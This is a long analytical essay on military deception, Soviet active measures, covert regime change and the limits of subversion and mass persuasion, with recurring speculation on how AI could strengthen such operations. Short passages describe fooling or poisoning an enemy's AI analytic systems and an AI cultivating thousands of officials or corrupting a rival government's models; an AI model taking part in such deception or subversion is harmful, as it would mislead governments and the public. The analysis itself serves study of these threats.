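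Whaley's collection was unlikely to include a deception that made fighting unnecessary, because he included only cases that opened a military operation. The closest case is the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. Soviet forces spent much of the summer on "exercises" near the border, which let Moscow prepare an invasion without openly committing itself, and the Czechoslovak army did not resist when they came. Deception helped the invaders arrive unopposed, but the occupation still required hundreds of thousands of troops, whose strength made resistance look hopeless.

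### Whether AI makes deception harder

Whaley argued in 1969 that surveillance and computer-aided analysis were improving faster than armies' ability to keep secrets. He expected surprise by secrecy alone to become rarer and surprise aided by deception to become more common. He based this on a rough impression of the numbers, but the reasoning still applies to AI, since an army that cannot hide has more reason to mislead.

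Better sensing makes some old tricks harder. A dummy tank that fools a camera may still look wrong on radar or in infrared, and AI can compare all three for thousands of vehicles at once. Imaginary divisions like Patton's would now need to show signs of fuel use, lorry movements and phones. Garbo and Harris wrote 315 letters, averaging 2,000 words each. AI would do that writing today, but it could also help the other side notice that Garbo's 27 invented agents never disagreed.

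Intentions are much harder to observe than vehicles. Satellites photographed the Russian build-up around Ukraine before the invasion of February 2022, and American officials predicted an attack, but several European governments doubted that Vladimir Putin would order one. Israel had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year before October 2023, but officers dismissed it as beyond Hamas's abilities, a mistake very similar to Israel's in 1973. Ukraine has also surprised Russia despite constant surveillance, by invading the Kursk region in August 2024 and by striking Russian bomber bases in June 2025 with drones smuggled in on lorries.

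An analytic system might avoid some human errors. Whaley proposed a machine that would search for patterns in an enemy's military posture without preconceptions, then compare them with everything the enemy could possibly do. Modern AI could attempt this, and could flag again the warnings that people had explained away. But a system that learns from an enemy's past behaviour can become biased towards predicting more of the same. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for forecasting from a run of identical outcomes, gives the chance of a different outcome after *n* of them as 1/(*n* + 2). After 20 call-ups of reservists that all ended peacefully, it gives a 4.5% chance that the next one leads to war. A good system would use much more evidence than that, but a patient deceiver can stage peaceful call-ups to mislead it. Making the system more sensitive would let a deceiver set off repeated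 false alarms until the leaders stop listening.

A deceiver can also target the analytic system itself. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make recognition software mislabel it. A deceiver might paint such a pattern on a vehicle, although many patterns fail when the angle or light changes, and radar would not detect the paint. Corrupting the system's training data could do more damage, because the error would affect every report the system handled. If several agencies rely on the same model, their agreement is weak evidence, as it was among Garbo's sub-agents.

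On balance, AI should make it harder to hide or fake an army, but it should help much less in judging whether a government intends to use one. The Allies got feedback on their deceptions by breaking German codes. Testing a lie on a copy of the enemy's AI model would provide only some of that feedback, because it would not show whether the enemy commander believed the model's report or had moved any troops.

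## Soviet active measures and what they achieved

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union tried to change other countries' policies in peacetime through operations that Soviet officials called active measures. Unlike wartime deception, these operations were not meant to set up a military attack. According to a US government paper in the Reagan Library, the officials used the term for operations meant to affect policy, as distinct from espionage. By that standard, a forged letter succeeds only if it changes what a government does, however many newspapers print it.

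### The machinery

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ran active measures through a unit called Service A. By 1985 Service A had about 80 officers at the KGB's foreign intelligence headquarters and another 30 to 40 in the offices of Novosti, a Soviet news agency, according to the historian Thomas Boghardt in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2009). The KGB expected each of its foreign intelligence officers to spend a quarter of their time on active measures. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 60 officers in its disinformation section, Department X. The Czechoslovak and Bulgarian services also helped.

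Many ideas for active measures came from officers abroad, who read the local press for usable material, but headquarters rejected most of these ideas. The KGB carried out hundreds of small operations a year, such as a single forgery or planted article. Ladislav Bittman, a Czechoslovak disinformation officer who defected in 1968, thought these small operations had rather little impact. Larger campaigns needed the approval of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, and could run for years. The KGB supplied forgeries and rumours for these campaigns, and the official press repeated them. The Communist Party's International Department brought in foreign communist parties, secret radio stations and front organisations, which looked independent but took direction from Moscow. The intelligence services also used agents of influence, such as journalists or scientists who promoted the Soviet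 line, sometimes without knowing where their material came from.

Estimates of the scale of Soviet active measures are weak. In 1980 the CIA put their annual cost at $3 billion and considered this conservative, but most of that was for open propaganda such as Radio Moscow and the news agency TASS. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected, reported that the KGB planted 5,510 stories in the Indian press in 1975, but this count doesn't show how many people believed them.

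### The AIDS campaign

In July 1983 the *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper backed by the KGB, printed an anonymous letter blaming AIDS on American biological weapons research at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Other papers ignored it. The earliest firm proof of a KGB campaign is a telegram the KGB sent to Bulgarian intelligence on 7 September 1985, quoted in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*. The KGB wrote that it wanted people abroad to believe that AIDS came from secret American weapons experiments that had "spun out of control". A Soviet weekly revived the story in October 1985.

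Jakob Segal, a retired biophysicist in East Berlin, made the Soviet story that the United States had created AIDS seem scientifically credible. He argued that researchers at Fort Detrick had spliced two viruses together to make HIV and tested it on prisoners. In 1986 KGB and Stasi officers handed out his pamphlet at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare, and newspapers in 25 African countries reported his claims. By late 1987 the story had appeared in more than 200 periodicals in 80 countries.

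Historians disagree about how much of this was the Stasi's doing. Boghardt, relying partly on Günter Bohnsack, a former officer of Department X, portrayed Segal as the Stasi's unwitting front man. Geissler and Sprinkle, in *Disinformation squared* (2013), searched the Stasi's archive and found no document mentioning the story before 1986. They concluded that Segal had acted on his own and that the Stasi had trouble keeping track of him. Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring, who defended a larger role for the Stasi, have since described that role cautiously. Selvage's *Operation “Denver”* (2019) limits the Stasi's part in 1985 and 1986 to watching Segal, helping to publish and distribute the Harare pamphlet, and arranging some of his interviews. Stasi officers destroyed or removed about 90% of their foreign intelligence files in 1989 and 1990, so a closer connection remains possible. The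 KGB's role is not in doubt, since the head of Russian foreign intelligence admitted it in 1992.

Belief that the AIDS virus was man-made was common later. Boghardt cites a 1992 survey in which 15% of Americans thought it definitely or probably true that a government laboratory had created the virus deliberately. In 1997, 29% of African Americans thought it true or possibly true that someone had created AIDS in a laboratory to infect black people. In a 2005 study, nearly half of African Americans thought AIDS was man-made, over a quarter thought it came from a government laboratory, and 12% thought the CIA had created and spread it.

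These figures do not establish how much of the belief came from Soviet propaganda. The survey questions differed, so the results do not show a trend, and none of the surveys compared people who had heard the Soviet story with people who had not. In 1983, some gay Americans were already accusing their government of making the virus. African Americans had good reason for suspicion, because the US Public Health Service had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Soviet writers and American conspiracy theorists also borrowed from each other. The Wilson Center suggests treating any mention of Fort Detrick as a sign of KGB influence, but none of the survey questions that Boghardt quotes mentioned it. That sign is also unreliable, because followers of Lyndon LaRouche, an American political extremist, spread a version in which Soviet agents had made the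 virus at Fort Detrick.

The campaign is harder still to connect to policy. Soviet broadcasts urged Turkey to close American bases, calling them breeding grounds for AIDS, but Boghardt reports no base that closed as a result. The most serious policy consequence may have come after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (2020), an interview in The MIT Press Reader, Selvage says that the South African president Thabo Mbeki came to believe several conspiracy theories about AIDS, including the Fort Detrick one. Delays in providing HIV drugs under Mbeki may have contributed to as many as 300,000 deaths. But Mbeki was best known for doubting that HIV causes AIDS, whereas Segal's theory assumed that it does.

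### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb designed to release more radiation and less blast than other nuclear weapons. The US Army wanted it for use against Soviet tanks in Europe. In July 1977 the Soviet Union began a campaign to stop it. *Research and Analytical Evaluation of the Soviet Union and Modernization of Nuclear Weapons Forces in Europe* (Rothenberg, 1982) describes the campaign as involving the whole Soviet propaganda apparatus. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to heads of government, and front organisations held protests. In the Netherlands, communists worked with religious peace groups on a petition that drew more than a million signatures.

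On 7 April 1978 President Jimmy Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb. According to Rothenberg, Moscow concluded that its campaign had worked. CIA director William Casey also credited the campaign, telling guests at a 1984 Halloween party that the Soviets had spent about $100 million "to pull that off", as InsideHook's *Inside a ‘$100 Million’ Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago* reports. His remark is poor evidence of what the campaign cost and even poorer evidence that it changed Carter's mind.

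Opposition to the neutron bomb began without Moscow's help, after the *Washington Post* revealed plans for a "neutron killer warhead" on 6 June 1977 and set off a political storm a month before the Soviet campaign. In *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, Viola (2015) argues from declassified documents that Carter deferred the weapon because he doubted its military value and feared that using it would lead to a wider nuclear war. Viola rejects the usual explanation that European resistance decided the matter. He may overstate his case, since he also quotes Carter saying in August 1978 that he would produce and deploy the weapon if the Europeans would commit to accepting it. Soviet agitation probably added to European reluctance, but nobody has measured how much.

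Moscow also gained less than it thought. The United States quietly began making components for the weapon in 1978, and President Ronald Reagan approved full production in 1981, although the weapon never went to Europe. According to ADST, which collects American diplomats' recollections, the fiasco made Carter's administration more determined to get longer-range missiles into Europe.

### NATO's missiles

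In December 1979 NATO agreed to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, while offering to negotiate with Moscow. Encouraged by its apparent success against the neutron bomb, the Soviet Union ran a larger campaign against the missiles. The campaign combined peace proposals with threats, especially against West Germany, and Soviet allies paid for some of the organising. The German Peace Union, a small party that East Germany funded, helped run the Krefeld Appeal, a West German petition against the missiles that gathered several million signatures.

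Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the missiles in Bonn, London, Amsterdam and other cities, and many polls found majorities opposed. Most of these people would have feared a nuclear war on their own soil without Soviet encouragement. Churches and independent groups organised much of the movement, and many marchers also condemned the Soviet SS-20 missiles already aimed at them, a message Moscow had not funded. East German money may have made the protests larger and kept more of the criticism on Washington.

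The campaign failed in its main aim. In 1983 voters in West Germany and Britain elected governments that supported the missiles. The West German parliament approved deployment that November, and the first missiles arrived within days. A 1987 treaty removed them, but it also required the Soviet Union to destroy its own missiles of the same kind, about twice as many as the United States gave up.

### Two votes in Bonn

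The Stasi's best-known success was keeping Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, in office in April 1972. Brandt was close to losing his majority over his policy of reconciliation with the communist countries, which Moscow and East Berlin wanted him to continue. The opposition leader, Rainer Barzel, called a vote of no confidence to replace him. Barzel needed 249 votes and got 247, according to Picture Alliance. The Stasi had paid just two opposition deputies, Julius Steiner and Leo Wagner, 50,000 marks each to withhold their votes. The Bundestag approved Brandt's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw the next month.

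The evidence for the payments is good. Shimer's *A Cold War Case of Russian Collusion* draws on newly available evidence and an interview with Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence. The historian Daniela Münkel, writing for the agency that kept the Stasi's records, states that the Stasi saved Brandt's government by buying votes.

It is less certain that the payments decided the result. Barzel would still have lost with one more vote, so the bribes mattered only if both men would otherwise have voted for him. In 1973 Steiner confessed to selling his vote, but according to Time he said the 50,000 marks came from a member of Brandt's own party. If he took money from both the Stasi and Brandt's party, the party might have bought his vote without the Stasi's help. The Willy Brandt Biography's *Dare more democracy* notes that it is still unclear whether West German politicians on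 either side also paid for votes.

The operation also did not have to change anyone's opinion of Brandt. The public seems to have liked his policy anyway, since his coalition won a larger majority in an election that November. But the Stasi could not control what happened afterwards, and Brandt resigned in 1974 after West German investigators discovered that one of his aides, Günter Guillaume, was a Stasi spy. Münkel considers this one of Wolf's greatest failures.

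### Why the services overstated their success

Officers who had to spend a quarter of their time on active measures also had to show results. They could easily count articles, but neither they nor their superiors could see what would have happened without the articles. In a 1987 telegram to the Bulgarians about the AIDS campaign, the KGB reported that "it was possible to widely disseminate this version", but did not mention any government changing its policy. When the bestselling novelist Johannes Mario Simmel used Segal's theory in a book, Wolf proudly stacked ten copies on his desk.

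Some of the claims were probably false. Department X told the Bulgarians that it had secretly helped to pay for a West German television documentary featuring Segal. The film's makers deny this, and in 2017 a German appeal court accepted Geissler and Sprinkle's analysis in a defamation suit that one of them had brought over the allegation. Geissler and Sprinkle (2019), in *Were our critics right about the Stasi?*, describe the Stasi's efforts to spread the AIDS story as late, inept and inconsequential. They call the legend of the Stasi's success "disinformation about disinformation". Western agencies had little reason to correct such legends, because a powerful enemy helped to justify their budgets. Retired officers had little reason to correct them either, because the legends helped to sell their memoirs.

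Rid (2020) is cautious about the effects of such operations in *Active Measures*, for similar reasons. He considers the effects very hard to measure, even for the people who run the operations, and warns that exaggerating the operations' power helps the attacker. By contrast, Godson (2017), a scholar of intelligence, told the US Senate that active measures had given Moscow a strategic and tactical advantage despite its weak economy, and Selvage considers the AIDS campaign highly effective. These scholars are partly judging different effects. Selvage is right that the AIDS story spread widely and that many people came to believe something like it. But a strategic advantage should be visible in what other governments did, and on that measure Rid's caution fits the four cases better.

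### Exposure as a countermeasure

In 1981 the United States set up the Active Measures Working Group, with officials from the State Department, the CIA and other agencies, to expose Soviet operations. The group published reports, showed forgeries to journalists and telephoned editors who had printed Soviet stories, a method the Wilson Center describes as "Report-Analyze-Publicize". To rebut the story that Americans had made the AIDS virus, it quoted the Soviet bloc's own scientists. They included Viktor Zhdanov, the leading Soviet expert on AIDS, who had mocked the idea by suggesting that perhaps Martians had made the virus.

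Careless rebuttals could help the Soviets. In 1986 a State Department spokesman wrongly said that the *Patriot* had never printed the original letter. Officials had searched only as far back as January 1984. A Soviet newspaper responded by reproducing the page.

In October 1987 the US secretary of state, George Shultz, complained to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, about the Soviet story that the United States had created AIDS. Soon afterwards the Soviet Academy of Sciences disowned the story in a government newspaper, and Soviet coverage of it fell sharply. *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) credits the US Active Measures Working Group with making top Soviet leaders feel the consequences of disinformation. But AIDS was also spreading in the Soviet Union, whose scientists wanted American help, and Gorbachev was seeking better relations with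 Washington. Exposure probably worked because Moscow by then wanted American cooperation and risked losing it.

It did not stop other active measures. During 1987 Soviet media launched new false stories that the CIA had killed the members of the Jonestown cult and that rich Americans were butchering Latin American children for their organs. The later surveys suggest that exposure also did little to change the minds of people who already believed the AIDS story. A government can sometimes make an attacker stop spreading a rumour, but it cannot stop other people who have taken it up from repeating it.

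### A few people or millions

Buying two deputies had a more visible effect than any of the three mass campaigns, partly because a parliamentary vote has an exact result. A small shift in European opinion in 1977 would have left no clear trace, even if it had influenced Carter. Failed bribes are also likely to stay secret, so one success does not show that bribery usually works.

The Stasi also needed a very close vote. Its two bribes would have achieved nothing if Barzel had had five votes to spare. Estimating how often covert operations have found such openings, and brought down or saved governments, would require a much larger set of cases.

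AI would have solved some of the KGB's problems. The *Patriot* letter contained mistakes typical of a Russian translator, such as "virus flu" instead of "flu virus", which a language model would not make. But the KGB was already planting about fifteen stories a day in India, so it hardly lacked material. In Bonn, the Stasi needed to know which deputies would take money and to reach them before the vote.

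## How often subversion has decided outcomes without major fighting

The best count of how often covert operations bring down governments comes from the United States, which has opened many of its Cold War files. For her 2018 book *Covert Regime Change*, the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke searched the National Archives and several presidential libraries for American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. She found 64 covert attempts and 6 overt ones.

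### American attempts to replace governments

O'Rourke counted a covert attempt as a success if a US-backed government took power. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of O'Rourke's book, reports that 25 covert attempts succeeded by that measure and 39 failed, a success rate of 39%. About two-thirds of the overt attempts succeeded, but there were only six, so one different result would have changed that rate by 17 percentage points.

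The 39% figure probably overstates how often subversion wins without fighting. Some attempts relied on election funding, coups or assassination plots, but many others supported dissident groups, some of which fought long wars. The figure also counts as successes any changes of government that Washington's clients would have achieved without its help.

Success depended heavily on the target. The United States did best against weak democracies that were already its allies. It succeeded about half the time when it tried to stop a government from becoming a threat or to keep a weaker neighbour under its influence. Its offensive operations, which aimed to overthrow existing rivals, failed 18 times in a row before a success in Afghanistan in 1989. If each of those attempts had had a 15% chance of success, 18 straight failures would have happened only about one time in twenty. But the attempts were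 not independent, because the United States launched 15 of them in 1949 and 1950 and all 18 relied on supporting dissidents. They are therefore better evidence against that method than against subversion in general.

Replacing a government also achieved less than Washington had hoped. Over the following decade, the new governments were no less likely to have a militarised dispute with the United States than governments it had left alone. They did not trade more with it or vote with it more often at the United Nations. When an attempt failed, the surviving government became considerably more likely to clash with the United States. Civil war and mass killing were also more common in the targeted countries, especially after failed attempts. Some of this probably happened because the United States tended to target governments it was already quarrelling with.

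O'Rourke found that most operations failed to stay covert and caused unexpected blowback. The failed Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, for example, brought Cuba closer to the Soviet Union and helped cause the Cuban missile crisis, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

O'Rourke argues that presidents kept trying because secrecy moderately lowers the chance of success but greatly lowers the cost, so an operation that will probably fail can still look worthwhile. The political scientist Ryan Grauer, one of the roundtable's reviewers, doubts that this was rational, because only 4 of the 19 operations that the United States had started and finished by 1958 had succeeded. If O'Rourke is right about costs, AI that reduced the cost of subversion would lead to more attempts even if it did not raise the success rate.

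### What decided the successful cases

Five well-known cases come close to victory without fighting. They were chosen as favourable examples, so they are more useful for learning what success required than for estimating how often subversion succeeds.

Germany took over Austria in March 1938 without a battle. Hitler had bullied the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, at a meeting on 12 February, and the German high command then spread false reports of military preparations to keep up the pressure. Schuschnigg put Arthur Seyss-Inquart, a Nazi sympathiser, in charge of the police. When Schuschnigg called a referendum on Austrian independence in March, Hermann Göring telephoned ultimatums to Vienna until Schuschnigg resigned. Göring also dictated a telegram in which Seyss-Inquart supposedly asked for German troops. Schuschnigg had already told the army not to resist.

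The false reports and the telegram helped, but the threat they exaggerated and excused was real. Austrian Nazis had tried to seize power in July 1934. They murdered the chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, but the coup collapsed, and Italy moved troops to the frontier to warn Germany off. By 1938 the Austrian Nazis had more influence inside the state, Germany had a much larger army, and Italy had changed sides.

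Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 also depended on soldiers. After Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fell from power in February, Russia's local proxies organised protests around government buildings, and troops without insignia took over the regional parliament and surrounded Ukrainian bases. Moscow then coordinated a referendum that approved secession before Ukraine could react. Moscow added to the confusion by denying that the troops were Russian. But Russia already had a large naval base in Crimea, many residents sympathised with Russia, and the new government in Kyiv had only weak control over its forces.

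Similar tactics worked less well in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) describes how pockets of local resistance there gave Kyiv the chance to launch a counter-campaign, which led to a long war. It also reports that an earlier Russian effort to turn Ukrainians against an agreement with the European Union, which included a series of rock concerts, had no measurable results. Pressure on President Yanukovych did work, and he withdrew from the negotiations after a secret meeting with Vladimir Putin. Tens of thousands of Ukrainians then protested, and within three months his government had collapsed.

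The Soviet Union won in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 through a powerful local ally, the Communist Party, which had taken 38% of the vote in a free election in 1946 and held the premiership and the interior ministry. Twelve non-communist ministers resigned in protest at the party's packing the police with its supporters, hoping to force an early election. The communists mobilised trade unions and an armed workers' militia, and after five days President Edvard Beneš accepted a government they controlled. Soviet troops had left in 1945, and when a Soviet envoy urged the communist leader, Klement Gottwald, to ask for military help, he declined.

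The communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948 is the best example of a state gaining control of another without using its own army. President Beneš still had reason to fear that the Soviet army would return if he resisted. Moscow also had a mass party with years of experience in office, which skilful messages could not have created in a few months. It also benefited from the non-communist ministers' mistake of resigning.

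In 1953, American and British intelligence services combined manipulation with a military coup in Iran. They paid newspapers, politicians and street gangs to turn opinion against the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, and got the shah to sign a decree dismissing him. The first attempt failed on the night of 15 August, and the shah fled the country. Four days later, crowds and army units overthrew Mosaddeq in street fighting that killed a few hundred people at most. Historians disagree about how much of the second attempt the CIA organised. Some of the army and clergy had their own reasons to oppose Mosaddeq, and a British oil embargo had already damaged the economy.

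According to Kastner and Wohlforth, the 1953 coup in Iran brought 25 years of strategic advantage, followed by the Islamic Revolution of 1979 and more than 45 years of enmity. *The 1953 Overthrow of Iranian Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddeq* (Lindsay, 2026) reports a survey in which historians of American foreign policy ranked the coup as the fourth-worst US foreign policy decision. When Lindsay wrote, the United States had been at war with Iran for nearly five months. The coup was only one cause of that hostility, but its planners could not control its consequences.

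Deception contributed most in Guatemala. In June 1954 Carlos Castillo Armas, a CIA-backed exile, invaded with about 500 men. A few CIA aircraft attacked towns, while a CIA radio station pretending to broadcast from the Guatemalan jungle reported large rebel columns that did not exist. The American who ran the station later recalled tricking a defector from the Guatemalan air force. The man refused to appeal to his fellow pilots on air, but after some drinks he acted out what he would have said, and the station broadcast a secret recording of it. President Jacobo Árbenz then grounded his air force because he no longer trusted the pilots.

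Government forces beat the rebels in some clashes, but the army's officers refused to go on fighting, and Árbenz resigned on 27 June. The broadcasts made the rebellion look stronger than it was. Many officers also feared that the United States would invade if they defeated Castillo Armas, and it had the power to do so. The same broadcasts on behalf of a small country would have frightened them much less. Six years later Guatemala entered a civil war that killed about 200,000 people.

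A better deceiver could have improved the Guatemalan operation, for example by faking the pilot's voice without his help. It would have made less difference in Austria or Crimea, where the target could see that resistance would probably fail.

### When the target is a great power

In all five cases, the target was far weaker than the state behind the operation. Kastner and Wohlforth's history of subversion between great powers includes a failed attempt that ended in war. Philip II of Spain lost the title of king of England when his wife, Mary I, died in 1558, and he wanted to bring the country back under Habsburg and Catholic influence. He tried marriage negotiations and alliances, then encouraged Catholic uprisings and plots to overthrow or kill Elizabeth I. Elizabeth retaliated by supporting the Dutch rebels fighting Philip. In 1588 Philip sent the Armada to invade England, which also failed.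 Kastner says the classic pattern is that states go to war when subversion fails and both sides consider the issue existential.

Kastner and Wohlforth also describe a case in which subversion may have prevented a war. In the 1870s Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, feared that a restored French monarchy would threaten newly unified Germany, so he used bribes and a press campaign to encourage the French to keep their republic. Kastner compares subversion to fertiliser, because it can tip the balance but it isn't always clear how much it mattered. Bismarck's influence is hard to judge because the French royalists were also quarrelling over who should be king.

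They conclude that great powers generally subvert one another sparingly, and mostly with propaganda and disinformation, because they would lose too much from escalation. Wohlforth had reached a similar view in a 2020 article, *Realism and great power subversion*, where he argued that simply weighing what states stand to gain and lose explains why subversion is limited between great powers at peace, much greater between those at war, and most violent against weak states. He found that the conditions for highly consequential subversion between great powers are limited and reversible.

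This leaves two explanations for the lack of decisive successes between great powers. They may be very hard to achieve, or states may rarely try hard enough because they fear retaliation. If the second is right, the historical record understates what a determined attacker could do. Better persuasion would not remove that fear, but an attacker that expected to stay hidden, or to win before its rival could respond, would have less reason to hold back.

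### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's trilemma is meant to explain why subversion disappoints even when states try it. He starts from the two features that make subversion attractive. It is secret, which lowers the risk of retaliation. It is also indirect, because the attacker works through the victim's institutions or computers and so needs fewer resources of its own.

Both features make the work harder. The attacker must find a weakness in a system that someone else designed, exploit it without detection, gain control, and keep control until the operation has had its effect. A victim who notices can arrest the spy or repair the software, which usually ends the operation. These demands limit three things:

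- Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effects. It suffers because spies have to learn languages and customs, and hackers have to study unfamiliar software.
- Intensity combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets. It suffers because wider access brings more chances of discovery.
- Control covers both the attacker's hold on the system and what the system then does. It suffers because the attacker understands only part of the system, which may react in unexpected ways.

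A gain in speed, size of effect or control tends to reduce the other two. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target and so makes more mistakes. A larger effect requires reaching more systems, or better-protected ones. Tighter control requires longer preparation and usually fewer targets.

A subversive operation can be high in at most two of speed, intensity and control. Fast, intense operations tend to fail or escape control, while fast, well-controlled ones are too weak to matter. Intense, well-controlled operations take too long to be useful in a crisis. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took about five years to develop. Even so, it spread far beyond its target, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus firm discovered it.

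The historical cases fit this pattern loosely. The communists' takeover in Prague was decisive and well controlled, but it took years of preparation. The coup in Iran took months and had a large effect, but its sponsors could not control the long-term consequences. Crimea looks like an exception, because Russia moved quickly, achieved a great deal and kept control. But Russia used troops, and the operation no longer depended on secrecy once they held the parliament and had surrounded the bases.

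### The test in Ukraine

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five disruptive cyber operations against Ukraine. He chose Ukraine because conditions there favoured the attacker. Russia and Ukraine are close in language and culture, much of Ukraine's industry used Russian technology, and Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions. Sandworm, a highly skilled hacking group in Russian military intelligence, carried out four of the five. Maschmeyer interviewed Ukrainian specialists and studied leaked emails and forensic reports.

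| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers failed, but staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power for six hours |
| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of the city lost power for 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Malware destroyed data on about 500,000 computers in Ukraine and spread to 65 countries |
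| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Malware locked about 200 targets, most of them in Russia |

Only the NotPetya cyberattack measurably changed the balance of power. It cut Ukraine's gross domestic product by about 0.5% in 2017. But it also hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft and led to American sanctions and indictments. Ukraine continued to move towards the European Union.

BadRabbit is the most useful comparison because it used largely the same code as NotPetya. Sandworm made BadRabbit's encryption reversible, and the malware did not spread by itself. Sandworm had already broken into the networks of its critical infrastructure targets in Ukraine, while other victims had to click to install a fake software update. Sandworm had more control over BadRabbit than over NotPetya, but BadRabbit took twice as long to prepare and did a tiny fraction of the damage.

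Five operations, four of them by one group, are a small sample. Maschmeyer also treats failure to produce an effect as a sign of poor control, so an ambitious attack that fails for any reason seems to confirm his theory. The malware used in the 2016 attack, for example, could in theory have damaged equipment and cut power for days, but the hackers had missed that the grid's control system reversed network addresses, so it could not interpret their commands. That looks more like an ordinary programming error than an unavoidable result of the attack's ambition. The defenders also benefited from old equipment, which let staff restore power by switching to manual control. A country with a more automated grid might have recovered more slowly.

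Computer attacks are also a limited test of what political subversion can do. Maschmeyer's later book adds a study of how the KGB used undercover agents to crush the Prague Spring, the Czechoslovak reform movement of 1968. He concludes that traditional subversion probably remains more versatile and effective than cyber operations.

### Would AI loosen the trade-off?

Maschmeyer describes the trade-off between speed, intensity and control when all else is equal, including the attacker's skill. He allows for rare "unicorn" cases, in which hackers are exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky. Superhuman AI would make exceptional skill common. Suppose, for illustration, that the product of the three always equals the attacker's skill. An attacker with eight times the skill could then double all three, though it would still have to give up some of one to gain more of another.

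AI would speed up subversion most where the work is reading and writing. It could study millions of lines of code or a ministry's published rules in hours, and it might well have noticed the reversed addresses. It could do less to hurry people. An official who has known someone for a week will not hand over secrets, however good the conversation, and Gottwald's party needed years to fill the police with its supporters. But an AI could build relationships with thousands of officials at once and keep them ready for a crisis. That would make the final move fast, although each year of waiting would give the defender more time to discover these relationships.

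AI would increase intensity by running many operations at once. If each has an independent 1% chance of discovery, the defender has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one of 100. If AI cuts the risk to 0.1% per operation, that chance falls to about 10%, and the attacker can run 1,000 operations before it returns to 63%. The gain would be smaller if all the operations used the same AI model, because a defender who discovered one might learn to recognise the rest.

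Controlling a subversive operation depends on predicting its side effects. The attackers who released NotPetya seem to have underestimated how far it would spread. An AI could have simulated this beforehand, but an accurate simulation would have needed details of private networks in dozens of countries. Political side effects are even harder to predict. An excellent model of Iranian politics might have identified the officers who would turn against Mosaddeq in August 1953, but the revolution of 1979 depended on choices that the shah and his opponents had not yet made. AI's help with short-term prediction is more valuable to an attacker who cares only about the next few months, because such an attacker can ignore these distant effects.

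The main reply is that AI would not remove the causes of the trilemma, because the attacker would still need secrecy and still be working through someone else's system. Maschmeyer makes a similar argument about computer viruses. Because they spread automatically, cyber operations probably have an advantage in scale over traditional subversion, but each additional victim might notice them. Political subversion also needs suitable people inside the target country. An AI could have found Gottwald or the Iranian officers more quickly, but it could not have given them a party or an army.

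Secrecy may be a weaker constraint than the theory implies, because discovery protects only a victim who acts on it. All the power companies that Sandworm attacked in 2015 had found the intrusion months before the blackout, and none of them acted. The attacker's dependence on the victim's systems could also become a weaker constraint if the victim relied on technology that the attacker had made or corrupted. NotPetya entered Ukraine through updates to a popular accounting program, which businesses installed because they trusted the supplier. A government that ran its ministries on a rival's AI models would take a similar risk with its decisions, and the rival would know those models better than the ministries did.

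## Field experiments on political campaigns and the limits of mass persuasion

Most successful subversion has depended on a few people, such as party leaders, army officers or members of parliament. A state could instead try to persuade a rival's voters. Election campaigns try to persuade voters with money, local knowledge and open access to the media, but most randomised experiments have found that they change very few votes.

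### Where the minimal-effects view came from

Between the world wars, many writers believed that propaganda had enormous power over the public. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet looked for evidence of this power during the 1940 US presidential election by interviewing 600 residents of Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November. In *The People's Choice* (1944), they reported that only about 8% switched from one party to the other, while about half kept their original preference. People mostly saw material from the side they already favoured. Joseph Klapper's *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) reviewed later research and concluded that the media usually reinforce opinions and seldom convert anyone.

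Later scholars often rejected this view. One common objection was that two strong campaigns could cancel each other out, making it look as if neither had any effect. It was also hard to learn much by comparing people who had seen a party's advertising with people who hadn't, because parties choose their audiences. Randomised field experiments avoid both problems. The campaign picks at random which voters to contact, so any later difference between the groups is due to the contact or to chance.

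### What the experiments found

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combines 40 existing American studies with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the effect of mail, phone calls and canvassing on votes in general elections is zero. In the existing studies, contact during the last two months persuaded about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the data.

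Working America, a canvassing organisation, carried out the nine new studies in 2015 and 2016. In most of them, it first recruited voters by mail for online surveys on a wide range of subjects. Canvassers then visited these voters with either an unrelated placebo script or a persuasive script that asked which issue mattered most to the voter and explained the candidates' records on it. Later surveys compared the two groups. With these results added, the average effect of personal contact near a general election was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 1.7.

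Campaign contact months before an election often worked, but the effect faded. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that measured this. Only the figures in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Contact | Effect soon after early contact (pp) | Effect on the same voters later (pp) | Effect of contact near election day (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
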